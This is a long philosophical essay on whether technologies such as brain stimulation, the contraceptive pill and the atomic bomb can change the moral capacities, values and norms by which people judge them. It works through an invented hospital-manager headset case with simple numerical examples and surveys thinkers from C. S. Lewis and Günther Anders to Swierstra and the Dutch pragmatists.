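# Whether emerging technologies can change the moral capacities by which they are judged

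## The question and the terms needed to state it

People judge a new technology with the feelings, habits of reasoning, rules and concepts they already have. Some technologies can change these. Drugs and brain stimulation act on the brain directly, while a scanner changes what people notice, a contraceptive changes what they can do, and an AI adviser changes whom they ask for advice. People may therefore judge a technology differently once it is in use. Writers have worried about this since the 1940s, and philosophers of technology have built a literature on it. In *Do New Technologies Change Our Moral Norms?*, Hillenbrink and Löhr (2026) point out that the mechanical ventilator challenged the concept of death, autonomous weapons challenged the concept of responsibility, and gene editing challenged the concept of health.

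In an invented case, a hospital manager decides which patients her crowded wards will turn away, and she sleeps badly because of it. A company offers her a headset that stimulates her brain while she works. She would decide faster and sleep better, but she would also give less weight to the harm her decisions do to other people, and a few patients would fare worse as a result. She has to judge the offer with the concern for patients that she has now. If she accepts, she will have less of that concern when she looks back in a year, and she may well think she made a good choice.

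Laboratory work gives the case a little support. Hu, Moisa and Ruff (2026), in *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior*, applied alternating currents to volunteers' scalps while the volunteers chose how to divide money with strangers. The average weight volunteers put on the other person's payoff, estimated from their choices, rose from 0.13 under sham stimulation to 0.15 under real stimulation. This change was small and in the opposite direction from the headset's. It also concerned money rather than injury, and the team measured it only during the stimulation sessions. Other experimenters study something closer to harm by having people trade money against painful electric shocks. *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* used this design to test a hormone.

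### What can change

A moral capacity is an ability that people use in moral judgement and action, such as noticing harm, weighing others' interests, moral reasoning, empathy, imagination or self-control. *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change* (Swierstra 2013) describes values as supplying the "why" and norms the "how". People who value trust, for instance, accept a norm against breaking promises. People use concepts, such as death or consent, to sort cases into kinds, and this determines which cases a norm covers. An evaluative standpoint is the set of capacities, values, norms and concepts from which a person or a society judges at a given time.

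Each of these can change while the others stay the same. The headset changes a capacity. After a month of use, the manager still believes that patients' welfare matters and that she must not let people come to harm without a good enough reason, and she means the same thing by "harm" as before. But harm to a stranger moves her less, so she finds more reasons good enough. One could also say that she now gives a value less weight. Swierstra observes that people disagree less about which values are important than about which should take priority when two conflict. Both descriptions fit the manager's behaviour, but "capacity" is the better word when the change comes from what a person can feel or notice rather than from argument or custom.

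The contraceptive pill, for example, changed a norm among Dutch general practitioners. Before the pill, Swierstra reports, most of them discouraged contraceptives because the devices were unreliable and the doctors feared sharing responsibility for the abortions that followed. Because the pill was reliable, a doctor with the same wish to prevent abortions now had to recommend contraception, so the advice changed even though the value behind it did not.

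A value can weaken while a related norm stays the same. In an example from *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (van de Poel and Kudina, 2022), glass office doors lead people to expect transparency at work and reduce the value of privacy. An office with such doors might still keep its old rule about knocking.

Brain death is the standard example of a changed concept. Ventilators could keep a body's heart and lungs going after the brain had irreversibly stopped working, and transplant surgeons needed organs from bodies in roughly that state. After a committee at Harvard Medical School reported in 1968, doctors and lawyers increasingly counted such patients as dead. According to Swierstra, the line between living and dead moved, while the ban on taking vital organs from the living stayed in place. Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025) give a slightly different account in *Conceptual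 Mediation in Technomoral Change*, in which new norms came with the concept, among them the "dead donor rule", which forbids surgeons to cause a death by removing organs.

### The argument

Kudina and Verbeek (2019), in *Ethics from Within*, describe a dilemma about timing. When people develop a technology on the basis of their values, they do not yet know its social effects. By the time they do, the technology may have changed the values they use to assess those effects. *An absurdist ethics of AI* applies this dilemma to artificial intelligence.

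1. People judge a technology from an evaluative standpoint.
2. Using some technologies changes the user's standpoint.
3. The verdict from the changed standpoint may differ from the earlier verdict on the same technology.
4. Technology has touched every standpoint, so none offers neutral ground from which to choose between the two verdicts.
5. A verdict fixed before use is therefore unstable.

Premise 1 is philosophical and close to a definition, since it is only the claim that judging requires some capacities, norms and concepts. Premise 2 is empirical, and its truth varies from device to device. A better kettle, for example, does not change its owner's conscience. Premise 3 is a claim about what is possible, and simple arithmetic can establish it. Whether the verdict on an actual technology will reverse is also an empirical question.

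Premise 4 combines a historical claim, which is easy to support, with a philosophical one. Swierstra traces present disapproval of smoking partly to X-rays and to the computers used to uncover its statistical link with cancer, and concern for hungry people in distant countries partly to television and newspapers. But this history alone does not show that a standpoint shaped by technology cannot judge a particular device fairly. The manager's concern for strangers may owe a good deal to television, but it owes nothing to the headset she is judging. Similarly, jurors can be impartial despite the influences of their upbringing, as long as the defendant has not bribed them. Her earlier standpoint is not necessarily the right one, because somebody who has never used a device may also be ignorant about it. Still, the fact that every standpoint has a technological history does not imply that no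 standpoint is better placed than any other, and philosophers have proposed several rules for deciding which should count.

The word "unstable" in the conclusion is also ambiguous. It may mean that people could stop holding the verdict, which follows from premises 1 to 3. It may also mean that the verdict loses its authority once they stop holding it, which follows only if we add the disputed half of premise 4 and a further claim about what gives a verdict authority.

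### A worked example

Suppose that the headset brings a benefit of 10 and does a harm to others of 4, on some common scale, and that the manager multiplies the harm by a weight *w* before she subtracts it:

net value = 10 − 4*w*

Before use, her weight is 3, so the result is 10 − 12 = −2 and she rejects the headset. Using it lowers the weight to 2, so the result becomes 10 − 8 = +2 and she accepts it. The benefit and the harm to the patients have not changed. Her decision changes because the weight has crossed 2.5, the point at which the two sides balance. A weaker device that lowered the weight from 3 to 2.6 would leave the result at −0.4, and she would still reject it.

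Before use, she may count becoming a less concerned person as a harm in itself, apart from what happens to the patients, but afterwards she may not. The sum leaves out this harm. Including it would make the earlier figure more negative and widen the gap.

Her verdict could also flip with the weight still at 3. If a trial showed that the harm was 2 and not 4, the result would be 10 − 6 = +4. An onlooker would see her go from refusing to approving in both cases, but in the trial she learnt a fact, whereas the headset made her care less.

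### Verdicts before and after use

With the benefit and the harm held at 10 and 4, changes in the weight alone can produce every combination of verdicts.

| Before use | After use | Weight on harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Accepted | 2.4, then 2 | +0.4, then +2 |
| Rejected | Rejected | 3, then 2.6 | −2, then −0.4 |
| Rejected | Accepted | 3, then 2 | −2, then +2 |
| Accepted | Rejected | 2, then 3 | +2, then −2 |

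Acceptance both times shows that the verdict stayed the same despite whatever change took place. The standpoint may still have changed, as it did in the table, where the weight fell. The verdict may also be wrong, since people can make the same mistake twice.

A lasting rejection is more informative, at least where using the device tends to make people approve of it. If the manager has come to care less about patients and still thinks the headset harms them too much, her objection did not depend on her old level of concern. Such cases are hard to find because people who reject a device mostly do not use it. The evidence has to come from trials, from people who used the device under pressure, or from societies that adopted it over some members' objections.

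Later approval of a technology cannot by itself show whether people have corrected a prejudice or lost a moral concern. Promoters of new technology often cite vaccination, trains and in vitro fertilisation, which shocked people at first and were later accepted. The pill is another example. Religious authorities in the Netherlands warned that it would loosen sexual morals, and Swierstra thinks their fears were well grounded, though he supposes that most of his readers do not regard the change as corruption. The promoters do have a serious point. In *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change* (2022), van de Poel warns that deferring to existing norms may serve badly where a problem is new, as with climate change, or where a technology reinforces old injustices. But the manager's move from −2 to +2 was also a change from rejection to acceptance,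 and it was caused by a loss of concern.

The case of the pill is further complicated because its judges were not all the same people over time, and not all of them had changed. Forty years later, many Dutch citizens still lived by the older morality, and others had abandoned it before the pill arrived. A society's judgment can change greatly while its members' capacities, and even many members' opinions, stay the same.

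Cigarettes, by contrast, went from being accepted to being rejected. In Swierstra's youth, offering guests a cigarette was hospitable, but today it would shock them. Much of this change came from knowledge gained through X-rays and computers, so smoking did not itself change the people judging it. The table shows another way acceptance can turn into rejection, in which a device increases its user's concern for others until the user can no longer approve of the harm the device does to them. Rejection after use may thus come from better information, from greater sympathy, or conceivably from sympathy so strong that it interferes with good decisions, so it does not prove that the earlier acceptance was careless.

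### Changed judgement and changed moral truth

All four patterns describe what people judge, and people can judge wrongly. In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, Danaher and Sætra (2023) describe changes in morality as changes in how people perceive, understand and act on the good (what is worth pursuing) and the right (what is obligatory, permissible or forbidden). They do not mean changes in what is in fact good or right, and they add that the moral truth "could well be invariant across time and space". The claims that technology changes norms, that it changes moral capacities and that it changes what is right therefore each need separate support. History can support the first and experiments the second, but a record of changed opinion, however long, does not show that what is right has changed.

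Technology can change what is right by changing the circumstances in which a moral principle applies, and this is uncontroversial. In Swierstra's example, a person who cannot swim has no duty to swim out to someone who is drowning, but may acquire a duty to attempt a rescue by learning to swim or getting a boat. The contested claim is that the principle itself, or the proper weight of harm, changes because people have come to see it differently.

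How one assesses that claim depends on metaethics, the theory of what moral truths are, if there are any. Danaher and Hopster (2022), in *The normative significance of future moral revolutions*, list eight ways to respond to the prospect of future moral change and examine how far each depends on metaethical assumptions.

A moral realist holds that moral truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes. If the manager first judges the headset wrong and later judges it not wrong, at least one of those judgements is mistaken, on the account of realism that Hopster (2017) gives in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*. The headset has changed her view of the truth but not the truth itself. It may even have improved her view, if a weight of 3 was excessive, but the realist has trouble finding out whether it did. Hopster cites the philosopher Sharon Street's objection that if moral truths are wholly independent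 of attitudes, nobody has a guarantee that moral judgements track them. The manager would lack that guarantee for both her earlier and her later judgement. Ordinary opinion does not firmly support realism either. In an experiment that Hopster reports, most participants classed first-trimester abortion as a moral issue, but treated it as an objective one in only 15 per cent of cases. They treated robbing a bank to pay for a holiday as an objective issue in between 60 and 85 per cent of cases.

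For a relativist, both verdicts can be true, each relative to the standpoint behind it. "The headset is wrong" is true by the manager's earlier values and false by her later ones, and no further fact decides between them. On this view, a device that changes her standpoint changes what is right for her, so relativism is the only one of the three positions that makes the contested claim true almost automatically. It also gives her little basis for objecting to a device that would make her approve of anything. Swierstra insists that technology changes morality but denies that accepting this commits anyone to relativism.

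Constructivists try to tie moral truth to human standpoints while leaving room for error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, they hold that there are normative truths, constituted by what agents would agree to under specified conditions of choice. In Street's version, which Greif (2025) sets out in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, a person has a reason to do something if the judgement that she has that reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgements, given the facts. The manager could therefore be wrong by her own standards. Suppose that after a year with the headset she weights harm at 2 but still cares most about being someone patients can trust. If the lower weight does not withstand scrutiny from the standpoint of that stronger value, her approval of the headset is a mistake, whatever she now feels.

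Hopster builds on Street to define objectivity as "standpoint-invariance", meaning that an objective judgement holds across standpoints. The manager's rejection would fail that test when her weight falls from 3 to 2. Greif objects to Street's theory as a whole, arguing that it collapses into a relativism of individuals and gives people no means of evaluating their own distant past and future selves. If he is right, the theory can't help the manager in the case where she most needs it, because a strong enough headset would turn her into such a distant self.

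## Early arguments that technology would remake its judges, 1943 to 2009

In his 1943 book of lectures, *The Abolition of Man*, the literary scholar C. S. Lewis worried about a future in which some people knew enough eugenics and applied psychology to give all their descendants whatever conscience they chose. He called them the Conditioners and argued that only impulse could guide their choice.

### Choosing a conscience

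His argument has six steps.

1. When people gain power over nature, some of them gain power over others. Whoever controls aircraft or broadcasting can withhold them or use them against other people, and whoever uses contraception decides which later people will exist.
2. Human nature, including conscience, is the last part of nature that people will learn to control.
3. Earlier teachers passed on a morality that bound them as well. The Conditioners decide which morality to produce, so they stand outside it.
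4. They need a standard for that decision. But duty, kindness and concern for the survival of the species are all among the things they may or may not produce, so none of these can settle the matter.
5. They still have the motives that never claimed any justification, such as simply wanting something.
6. Those motives come from heredity, digestion and the weather. Nature therefore ends up ruling the people who thought they had conquered it.

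Lewis considered the suggestion that the Conditioners might simply give everyone what most people like, such as food, amusement and a long life, and asked why they would go to that trouble for others. If they answered "duty", they would be obeying a conscience they were supposed to be designing. Lewis was not predicting that they would be cruel.

Step 4 is the weak point, because even if the Conditioners can question each of their values, it does not follow that they must question all of them at once. Otto Neurath, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle, compared people revising their knowledge to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others. In the same way, the Conditioners could ask whether their descendants should be more patriotic or less, and answer by appeal to fairness and the prevention of suffering. They could later examine their idea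 of fairness by appeal to something else, so they would always have some standard to judge by.

Lewis allowed for more moral change than his conclusion suggests. He compared a good moral reformer to a great poet, who changes a language from within because he loves it, and he accepted that a reformer may show that one precept conflicts with a more basic one. He denied that anyone could keep reforming morality this way while regarding all of it as the effect of causes that people can now control. But a teacher who could make children believe either that 7 + 5 = 12 or that it is 13 still relies on arithmetic when she counts the exercise books. Lewis could reply that sums are true whatever anyone teaches, and that the Conditioners no longer think this about morality. In that case, their disbelief in moral truth has removed the standard, and the technology only lets them act on that disbelief.

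The philosopher Carlsmith (2024) likens the Conditioners to the people who will shape the values of advanced AI, but he objects to Lewis's claim that people must either obey absolute values or be raw material for masters who have only their natural impulses. Carlsmith thinks this leaves out the more attractive ways of living without objective values, and that fear of the second option is no evidence for the first. He does grant that Lewis raises one serious difficulty. Suppose a Roman father teaches his son that it is sweet to die for one's country. If there is no moral truth for the father to pass on, it is hard to say how his teaching differs in kind from conditioning, since both cause a change in the boy that the father happens to want.

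Carlsmith also denies that shaping the values of the future has to be tyranny. Breaking into a sleeping woman's house and altering her brain overrides values she already has, but causing a kind person to be born instead of a different, unkind one overrides nobody's values, because the kind person had none beforehand. Influence over distant generations is mostly of the second kind. The hospital manager's case is different because she already exists and cares about her patients, although she can at least refuse the headset.

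Piecemeal revision answers Lewis's claim that the Conditioners would have no standard, but it is also dangerous. Suppose the company offers the manager five small headsets in turn, each of which has a benefit of 2 and a harm to others of 0.6, and lowers her weight on harm by 0.2. At her starting weight of 3, the first is worth 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, so she accepts it. The second, judged at 2.8, is worth 0.32, and the fifth, judged at 2.2, is worth 0.68. Her weight is then 2, and she would accept the original headset that she once rejected. She had a standard at every step and applied it correctly. Neurath's sailors stand on other planks while they replace one, but she judged the devices by the same concern for patients that they were altering.

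Lewis thought that although earlier warnings about science may have proved false, the last step may still differ from all the steps before it. He mocked people who trusted a long run of safe steps by comparing them to a man who finds that a new stove halves his fuel bill and concludes that two such stoves would heat his house with no fuel at all.

### Deeds too large to feel

Günther Anders, a philosopher who fled Germany in 1933 and later settled in Vienna, thought that people could lose their moral bearings without anyone tampering with their consciences. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (*The Obsolescence of the Human*), Anders (1956) asked how technology was changing people before they could do anything with it, and set aside what Washington or Moscow was doing with it. His main example was the atomic bomb. *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, his 1957 essay, states the argument in a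 few pages.

Anders thought that machines had enabled people to do more than they could imagine, reversing what people had once taken for granted. He wrote that a person can repent of one murder and perhaps imagine ten, but can destroy a hundred thousand people without difficulty. Imagination and feeling hold people back from terrible acts, but neither can take in a deed of that size, and so "the more boundless the deeds, the smaller the hindrance." Anders called this mismatch the Promethean gap, after the Titan who stole fire for humankind. Fuchs's *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* lists several versions of it, including gaps between doing and feeling and between knowledge and conscience.

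On Anders's account, the moral capacity need not change. An official in 1957 may feel as much for a victim as his grandfather did, but his grandfather could not have killed the population of a city. Anders's claim is easier to believe than Lewis's because it requires no science of conscience. It also differs from premise 2 of the argument about changing standpoints, because the judge becomes inadequate to the case without changing.

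The argument depends on the claim that feeling is the main thing that restrains people. Laws also restrain them, and so does knowledge of the numbers, since someone who cannot feel the difference between ten deaths and a hundred thousand can still know which is worse. Anders must therefore also claim that such knowledge does little to stop anyone who lacks the feeling. His own essay is some evidence against this, because in it he uses reasoning to try to persuade readers that their feelings are too small. He also attributes people's calm about the bomb partly to specialised work. He observed that people who do such work learn to treat every problem as some expert's business, so they leave the bomb to politicians and soldiers and feel no need to fear it. That is a norm about who should worry, and people could drop it without imagining anything more vividly.

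Anders proposed two remedies. The first was to widen what he called moral fantasy, by practice if necessary; a University of Oxford notice for a talk on his work quotes his phrase "moral stretching exercises". The second was to examine devices as well as motives. Anders wrote that an official in the atomic field who searched his conscience would find nothing especially wicked there, so he should ask what principle his instruments act on and whether he could adopt it as his own. This adapts Kant's test of whether one could will the principle of an action as a universal law. An advantage of Anders's version is that a person with dulled feelings could still apply it.

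For Anders, radio and television were a case in which technology does change its judges. When he told a conference that broadcasting fed people phantoms in place of experience, somebody called out that people were free to switch the set off. Anders denied that this would help, because a person who switches off still lives among people who have not, in a world whose events are increasingly staged to broadcast well. He was right that abstaining does not bring back the old world. But a person who abstains may still notice things that viewers miss, which would be enough to support the heckler by showing that some comparison between the two is possible.

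### Cheaper values and adjusted ends

American writers of the late 1960s described a more ordinary process. Emmanuel Mesthene directed Harvard's Program on Technology and Society and wrote *How technology will shape the future* (1968). The philosophers Kurt Baier and Nicholas Rescher edited *Values and the Future* (1969), which, according to Reason's review, tried to forecast how a wide range of inventions would affect American values up to 2000. All three treated values partly as economists treat goods. Living up to a value takes time, money and effort, and means giving up other things. A new technology makes some values easier to live up to and others harder, and over time people rearrange their priorities in response.

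Suppose a woman has three free hours in the evening, and visiting her mother across the city would take all of them. She values the visit at 5 and the free evening at 6, so she stays at home. Then she gets a telephone. She values a call at only 3, but it takes half an hour, which she values at 1, so she calls. An observer would see her begin to keep in touch, although she cares about her mother exactly as much as before. Similarly, the Dutch doctors changed their advice when the pill became reliable, without changing their values.

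Two further changes may follow. Once calls are easy to make, her family may begin to expect them and treat silence as neglect, which is a new norm. Later she may come to rank family contact above rest, even when contact is difficult. Only this last change alters her priorities, and a month without the telephone could reveal it. If she went back to her quiet evenings, the ease of calling would explain her earlier behaviour. If she crossed the city to see her mother, that would show her priorities have changed. Mesthene's account fits the first result well but does not by itself predict the second.

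*Evolution of Technology* (2014), a set of Grinnell College course notes, quotes a passage in which Mesthene expected any given development to have both good and bad effects. He did not assume that the rearrangement would be for the better. But a critic in The New York Review of Books complained that his book did not start from any theory of how societies are built or change. The complaint matters here because someone sets the costs. The telephone was cheap for the daughter because a company had built a network and wanted customers.

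The political theorist Langdon Winner centred his account in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) on "reverse adaptation", which he defined as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means." He thought that people in large technical systems seldom choose a device to serve a purpose and then judge the result by that purpose, as the ordinary view of tools assumes. In his view, most people enter these systems at only one point, as workers or customers, and never see the whole process from purpose to result.

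He described how this adjustment happens when people whose jobs demand speed and efficiency apply the same standards to leisure, learning and conversation at home. A reader takes a course that measures words per minute and comes to see slow reading as a fault, although it gave her time to reflect. General purposes also narrow to fit particular equipment. Someone who wants to get about comes to want a car, and then the roads that cars need. Measurement has a similar effect. American high-school pupils spent much of their time practising for multiple-choice entrance examinations, and an official of the testing organisation said teachers had warned that schools would stop valuing writing unless the tests required it. Such a school would judge its success by the same tests that had changed its aims.

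Winner added that the organisations running large systems shape demand on purpose. They influence markets and regulators, look for new missions when the old ones run out, and advertise the needs that they then meet. Electricity companies, for instance, spent millions promoting luxury appliances while warning the public of an energy crisis. He accepted the objection that human needs have always depended on what is available, but replied that people now stimulate needs far more deliberately than in any earlier period. He said the resulting needs were not autonomous, though he did not call them false, since people really have them.

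This reply is stronger than it first looks, because the electricity companies had done something close to bribing the people who judged them. The reader who took up speed-reading because her friends admired it is a weaker case, as is much of what Winner described. Torres (2010), in *What are 'biological limitations' anyway?*, adds that what matters is why people hold a standard now, not whether they once rejected it as out of place. One person might want love to be more reliable because broken relationships make people miserable, while another might want this because machines are reliable and people ought to resemble them. Only the second has taken the end itself from technology. Torres's test also works for the speed-reader, provided she can still give reasons that are not just about reading speed.

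Mesthene's account concerns what people can do, and Winner's concerns how they judge those possibilities. Writers on human enhancement later drew the same distinction. *What is morally salient about enhancement technologies?* separates technologies' effects on what people can do from their effects on how people evaluate their options, and finds continuities with older technologies in both.

### Correction that comes too late

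David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can change a technology easily when it is new, but cannot then foresee its harmful effects. By the time they know the effects, the technology has become part of how they live and work, and changing it is slow and expensive. He mentioned an early British Royal Commission on motor cars, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

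Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the dilemma, so he advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes would show up quickly and cost little to correct, and to keep alternatives open. This advice assumes that people who discover a harmful effect will still recognise it as harmful, which Kudina and Verbeek's version of the dilemma puts in doubt.

Suppose a group of hospitals gives the headset to all its managers, who decide together whether to keep it. The benefit is 10, as before. Early trials suggest a harm of 2, but five years later everyone knows it is 4.

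| When the managers judge | Known harm | Weight on harm | Net value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At adoption | 2 | 3 | +4 | Adopt |
| Five years later, standards unchanged | 4 | 3 | −2 | Withdraw |
| Five years later, standards changed | 4 | 2 | +2 | Keep |

The second row is Collingridge's dilemma. The managers see their mistake but have to retrain staff and rebuild schedules to undo it. In the third row they have the same information and see no mistake. Collingridge's remedy does not help them, because they would leave the headsets on even though they could switch them off at no cost. Kudina and Verbeek proposed studying people's standards while they are just beginning to shift.

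Anders had noticed that some technologies are hard to withdraw even when everybody wants them gone. If governments destroyed every atomic bomb, people would still know how to make one, so the danger would remain and each generation would have to decide again not to use the bomb. Those decisions depend on a lasting standard, so the problem is harder if the standard can drift.

### Something that should not change

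The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas proposed that technology must leave some part of human life alone, so that at least one standard stays fixed. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which appeared in German in 1979, he argued that earlier moral thinkers dealt mostly with acts whose effects were near at hand, while modern technology can damage the conditions of life for people in the far future and can alter human beings themselves. He reasoned that only beings capable of responsibility can have duties, and concluded that their first duty is to ensure that such beings continue to exist. Nobody, in his view, may gamble with their existence for the sake of progress.

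Duties exist only where there are responsible beings, but it does not follow that such beings ought to exist. Similarly, promises require people who can promise, but that does not give anyone a duty to ensure that such people exist. Jonas saw this gap in the argument and tried to fill it with a theory of nature in which living things have purposes and it is better for purposes to exist than not. His example was the newborn child, whose mere existence, he argued, puts others under an obligation. The theory, if accepted, sets a firm limit on what may be done with technology. Readers who reject it can still accept the limit for the simpler reason that people who have lost the ability to take responsibility cannot correct any later mistake.

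Even so, the limit excludes very little. The manager with a weight of 2 can still take responsibility for her decisions, so Jonas's first duty does not require her to refuse the headset. Jonas also recommended using fear as a guide, since people often find out what they value by imagining its loss, and giving bad forecasts more weight than good ones. Anders, however, had described his own time as one in which people were unable to be afraid. If he was right, the people who most need Jonas's guide may be unable to use it. Grelz argues that Anders's 1956 book anticipated the global responsibility for which Jonas later argued.

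Jürgen Habermas looked for the limit in how people understand themselves. In *The Future of Human Nature*, published in German in 2001, he considered parents who choose their child's genes to suit their own preferences. His argument can be put in four steps.

1. People can treat one another as moral equals only if they regard themselves as authors of their own lives, and as owing their birth to no other person's design.
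2. Parents who design a child build their own intentions into her body. A daughter can grow up and reject her parents' expectations, but she cannot reply to a genome.
3. On learning this, she may see herself as partly someone else's product, and her relation to her designers as one that can never become equal.
4. If such design became common, it would damage the self-understanding on which moral equality rests.

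Habermas made an exception for preventing serious disease, where parents can reasonably presume that the child would have agreed. He also saw that people who had lost the sense of being equals by birth might no longer object to having lost it. He therefore could not rest his case entirely on the morality of equal respect, so he also appealed to whether people want to go on living in a moral community at all.

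In step 3, Habermas predicts how designed people would feel, but he had no such people to ask. He also exaggerates in step 2 how much genetic design differs from upbringing. Someone with genes for a good ear can refuse to play the violin, and the effects of a harsh childhood can be as hard to undo as those of a gene. Carlsmith's criticism of Lewis applies here too. He asks readers to suppose that a powerful being created them because they would come to have the goals they now have. They would be just as free to leave their jobs, since their bodies, minds and circumstances would be the same. This is a good answer to the claim that a designed person is less free, but it does not quite answer Habermas's worry about whether the designer and the designed person are equals. A person might resent having been designed while knowing that she is free.

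Allen Buchanan thought it was a mistake to look for a limit in human nature. In "Human Nature and Enhancement" (2009), he argued that altering human nature is not wrong in itself, because it contains bad traits as well as good ones, and that there is no reason to assume that removing some of the bad must endanger the good. He also addressed the fear that people who alter human nature will lose their ability to tell what is good. He argued that people already criticise human nature, for instance for its cruelty or its favouritism towards kin, so they must have some idea of the good that they did not simply take from human nature.

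Buchanan's first point is persuasive, and it counts against anyone who treats "natural" as a recommendation. His second point proves less than he needed. People who deplore human cruelty do so with human sympathy and reasoning. This shows that they can use some of their capacities to criticise others, as Neurath's ship illustrates, but not that they could still judge well after altering the sympathy they were judging with. The problem therefore depends largely on which trait a technology alters, and a drug that improves memory raises it far less than the headset does.

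Elsewhere Buchanan observed that people may have to enhance themselves just to keep some of the good things they have. Danaher develops this idea in *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*. He criticises ethicists for judging enhancements against a fixed background when other technologies are constantly changing it. In his example, a hospital replaces a surgeon with robots that are more precise and never tire. Patients may well do better, but the surgeon loses work that gave her life meaning. Drugs that steadied her hands and sharpened her concentration might have let her keep it. Danaher assumes that people should keep their present values even when others might be better, so his argument supports only enhancements that leave those values unchanged. It would not support a drug that made the surgeon stop caring about her work.

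### The reversal test

In 2006, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord published the reversal test, a way to check whether resistance to such changes is more than attachment to the way things are. Their main example was intelligence. Somebody who thinks it would be bad to raise people's intelligence should ask whether it would be good to lower it. If she thinks lowering it would be bad too, she needs to explain why the present level is about the best one. She may have a good explanation, such as the drawbacks of the transition itself or the risk of upsetting something that evolution has tuned. If she has none, there is reason to suspect that she favours the present level only because it is the present one.

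The test works well for traits such as height or memory, but less well for the trait a person judges with. Suppose the manager can run her wards in four ways, and the ways that bring larger benefits also do more harm.

| Policy | Benefit | Harm | Net value at weight 3 | Net value at weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very cautious | 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Cautious | 9.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Fast | 12 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
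| Very fast | 13.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

At her present weight of 3 she chooses the cautious policy. If her weight fell to 2 she would choose the fast one, and if it rose to 4 she would choose the very cautious one. By her present standard each of those scores 3 and the cautious policy scores 3.5, so she thinks a change in either direction would be bad. Bostrom and Ord would ask her why 3 is the right weight. But she would also resist change at a weight of 2, because a fall to 1 or a return to 3 would lead to a policy that scores 5.5, while the fast one scores 6. She would resist at both weights even if she had no special fondness for the present, because she measures the results by the weight she has. Failing their test is therefore no longer a sign of bias, though the test can still usefully make her look for reasons in favour of 3.

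In Bostrom and Ord's second version, something outside anyone's control changes the trait first. A chemical gets into the water supply and threatens to lower everyone's intelligence, so people undergo a treatment that keeps it steady. Years later the chemical disappears, and intelligence is about to rise above its old level. Hardly anyone would put the chemical back to prevent the rise, which suggests that there was no special reason to keep the old level. If the trait is concern for others instead of intelligence, it matters who answers. A reader answers with the concern she has today, but the people in the story would answer with whatever concern they had by then. Those who had become more concerned would refuse to go back. According to the figures in the table, so would those who had become less concerned.

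## The pragmatist reply: technology and morality change each other, 1997 to 2015

Jonas and Habermas each looked for a part of human life that technology must leave alone, so that people would keep a fixed standard to judge by. A group of Dutch philosophers gave up that search. They accepted that technology changes morality, thought the changes were often harmless and sometimes for the better, and wanted people to take part in them knowingly.

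### Morality as routine

Swierstra's *From Critique to Responsibility* (1997) described a shift in Dutch debates about technology. From the 1960s into the 1980s, people mostly discussed Auschwitz, Hiroshima, the environment, the conveyor belt and rule by experts. All of these concerned the survival of humanity, or at least of human beings as more than parts of a machine. Nobody defended atomic war or the destruction of nature, so the two sides could argue about who was endangering what without debating values. By the 1990s, people disagreed about the norms themselves, asking whether animals have intrinsic value, how to weigh safety against privacy, and whether parents may abort a severely handicapped foetus.

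Keulartz, Schermer and colleagues argued in *Ethics in Technological Culture* (2004) that moral philosophers were poorly equipped to help. They accused applied ethics of "technology blindness" and pointed out that a reader who looked up technology in the best-known handbook of medical ethics would find nothing. Moral change was missing from it too. Sociologists had shown in detail how technology and society shape each other, a process called co-evolution, but many refused on principle to judge the results. To combine the sociologists' knowledge with moral judgement, Keulartz and colleagues turned to the American pragmatist John Dewey.

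Dewey thought that morality consists mostly of routines that people follow without noticing. Something is already wrong with a person who has to consider carefully whether to kill an annoying colleague, even if he decides that it would be immoral. People start to reflect when a routine fails, for example because others break the norm, two norms conflict, or a new device creates a situation that the norm does not clearly cover. The Dutch group reserved the word "ethics" for this reflection. They described technology as destabilising a moral routine, after which people argue and may in time settle into a new routine or return to the old one.

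Swierstra (2015) often asks his students to write down the norms they are following in his class. They list norms that students regularly break, such as arriving on time, listening respectfully and switching off their phones, but they cannot call to mind the far larger number that everybody obeys. This makes the problem of changing standpoints worse. If the hospital manager wrote down her values before trying the headset, to check them a year later, she would probably leave out any she had never had reason to question, and she might lose some of those without noticing.

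### Hard and soft impacts

Governments have become fairly good at controlling what Swierstra calls the "hard" impacts of technology. An impact is hard if people can measure it, nearly everyone agrees that it is harmful, and the technology directly causes it. A reactor explosion meets all three conditions. Soft impacts are effects on people's relations, meanings, norms or values, and they usually fail at least one of these conditions. For example, some people worry that the internet makes readers shallow, but there is no agreed way to measure shallowness, others may think the new way of reading is just different, and the readers are partly responsible.

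He does not think the line between the two is neutral. Engineers and officials draw it partly to limit which effects they must answer for, and they leave the rest to private choice. The line also changes over time. Europeans once widely saw doing something "unnatural" as a clear harm and hardly noticed whether a technology was sustainable. Officials now take sustainability seriously and have little concern for whether something is unnatural.

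Researchers testing the manager's headset in a trial could count the patients who fared worse, which is a hard impact. Her reduced concern for them would be a soft impact. Psychologists would disagree about how to measure it, her employer might call it composure, and she chose to wear the device. But in the earlier calculation, her refusal turns into acceptance because the weight of her concern falls from 3 to 2. An official report giving only the benefit of 10 and the harm of 4 would be accurate but would omit the reason her verdict changed.

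### What the contraceptive pill changed

The pill is the group's favourite example of a soft impact. According to Swierstra, before the pill was introduced in the Netherlands, the prevailing view was that sex belonged within marriage and served reproduction. Abortion was a crime, and the law did not recognise rape within marriage. A few decades later, people could experiment sexually before marriage without disgrace, couples planned their children, and the law punished marital rape.

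He explains part of this by the pill's removal of most of the risk of pregnancy. That risk, and the shame that fell on unmarried mothers, had helped to enforce chastity. Swierstra pictures morality as a force field in which norms and values pull against each other, and a technology can change how hard each one pulls or how many people feel it.

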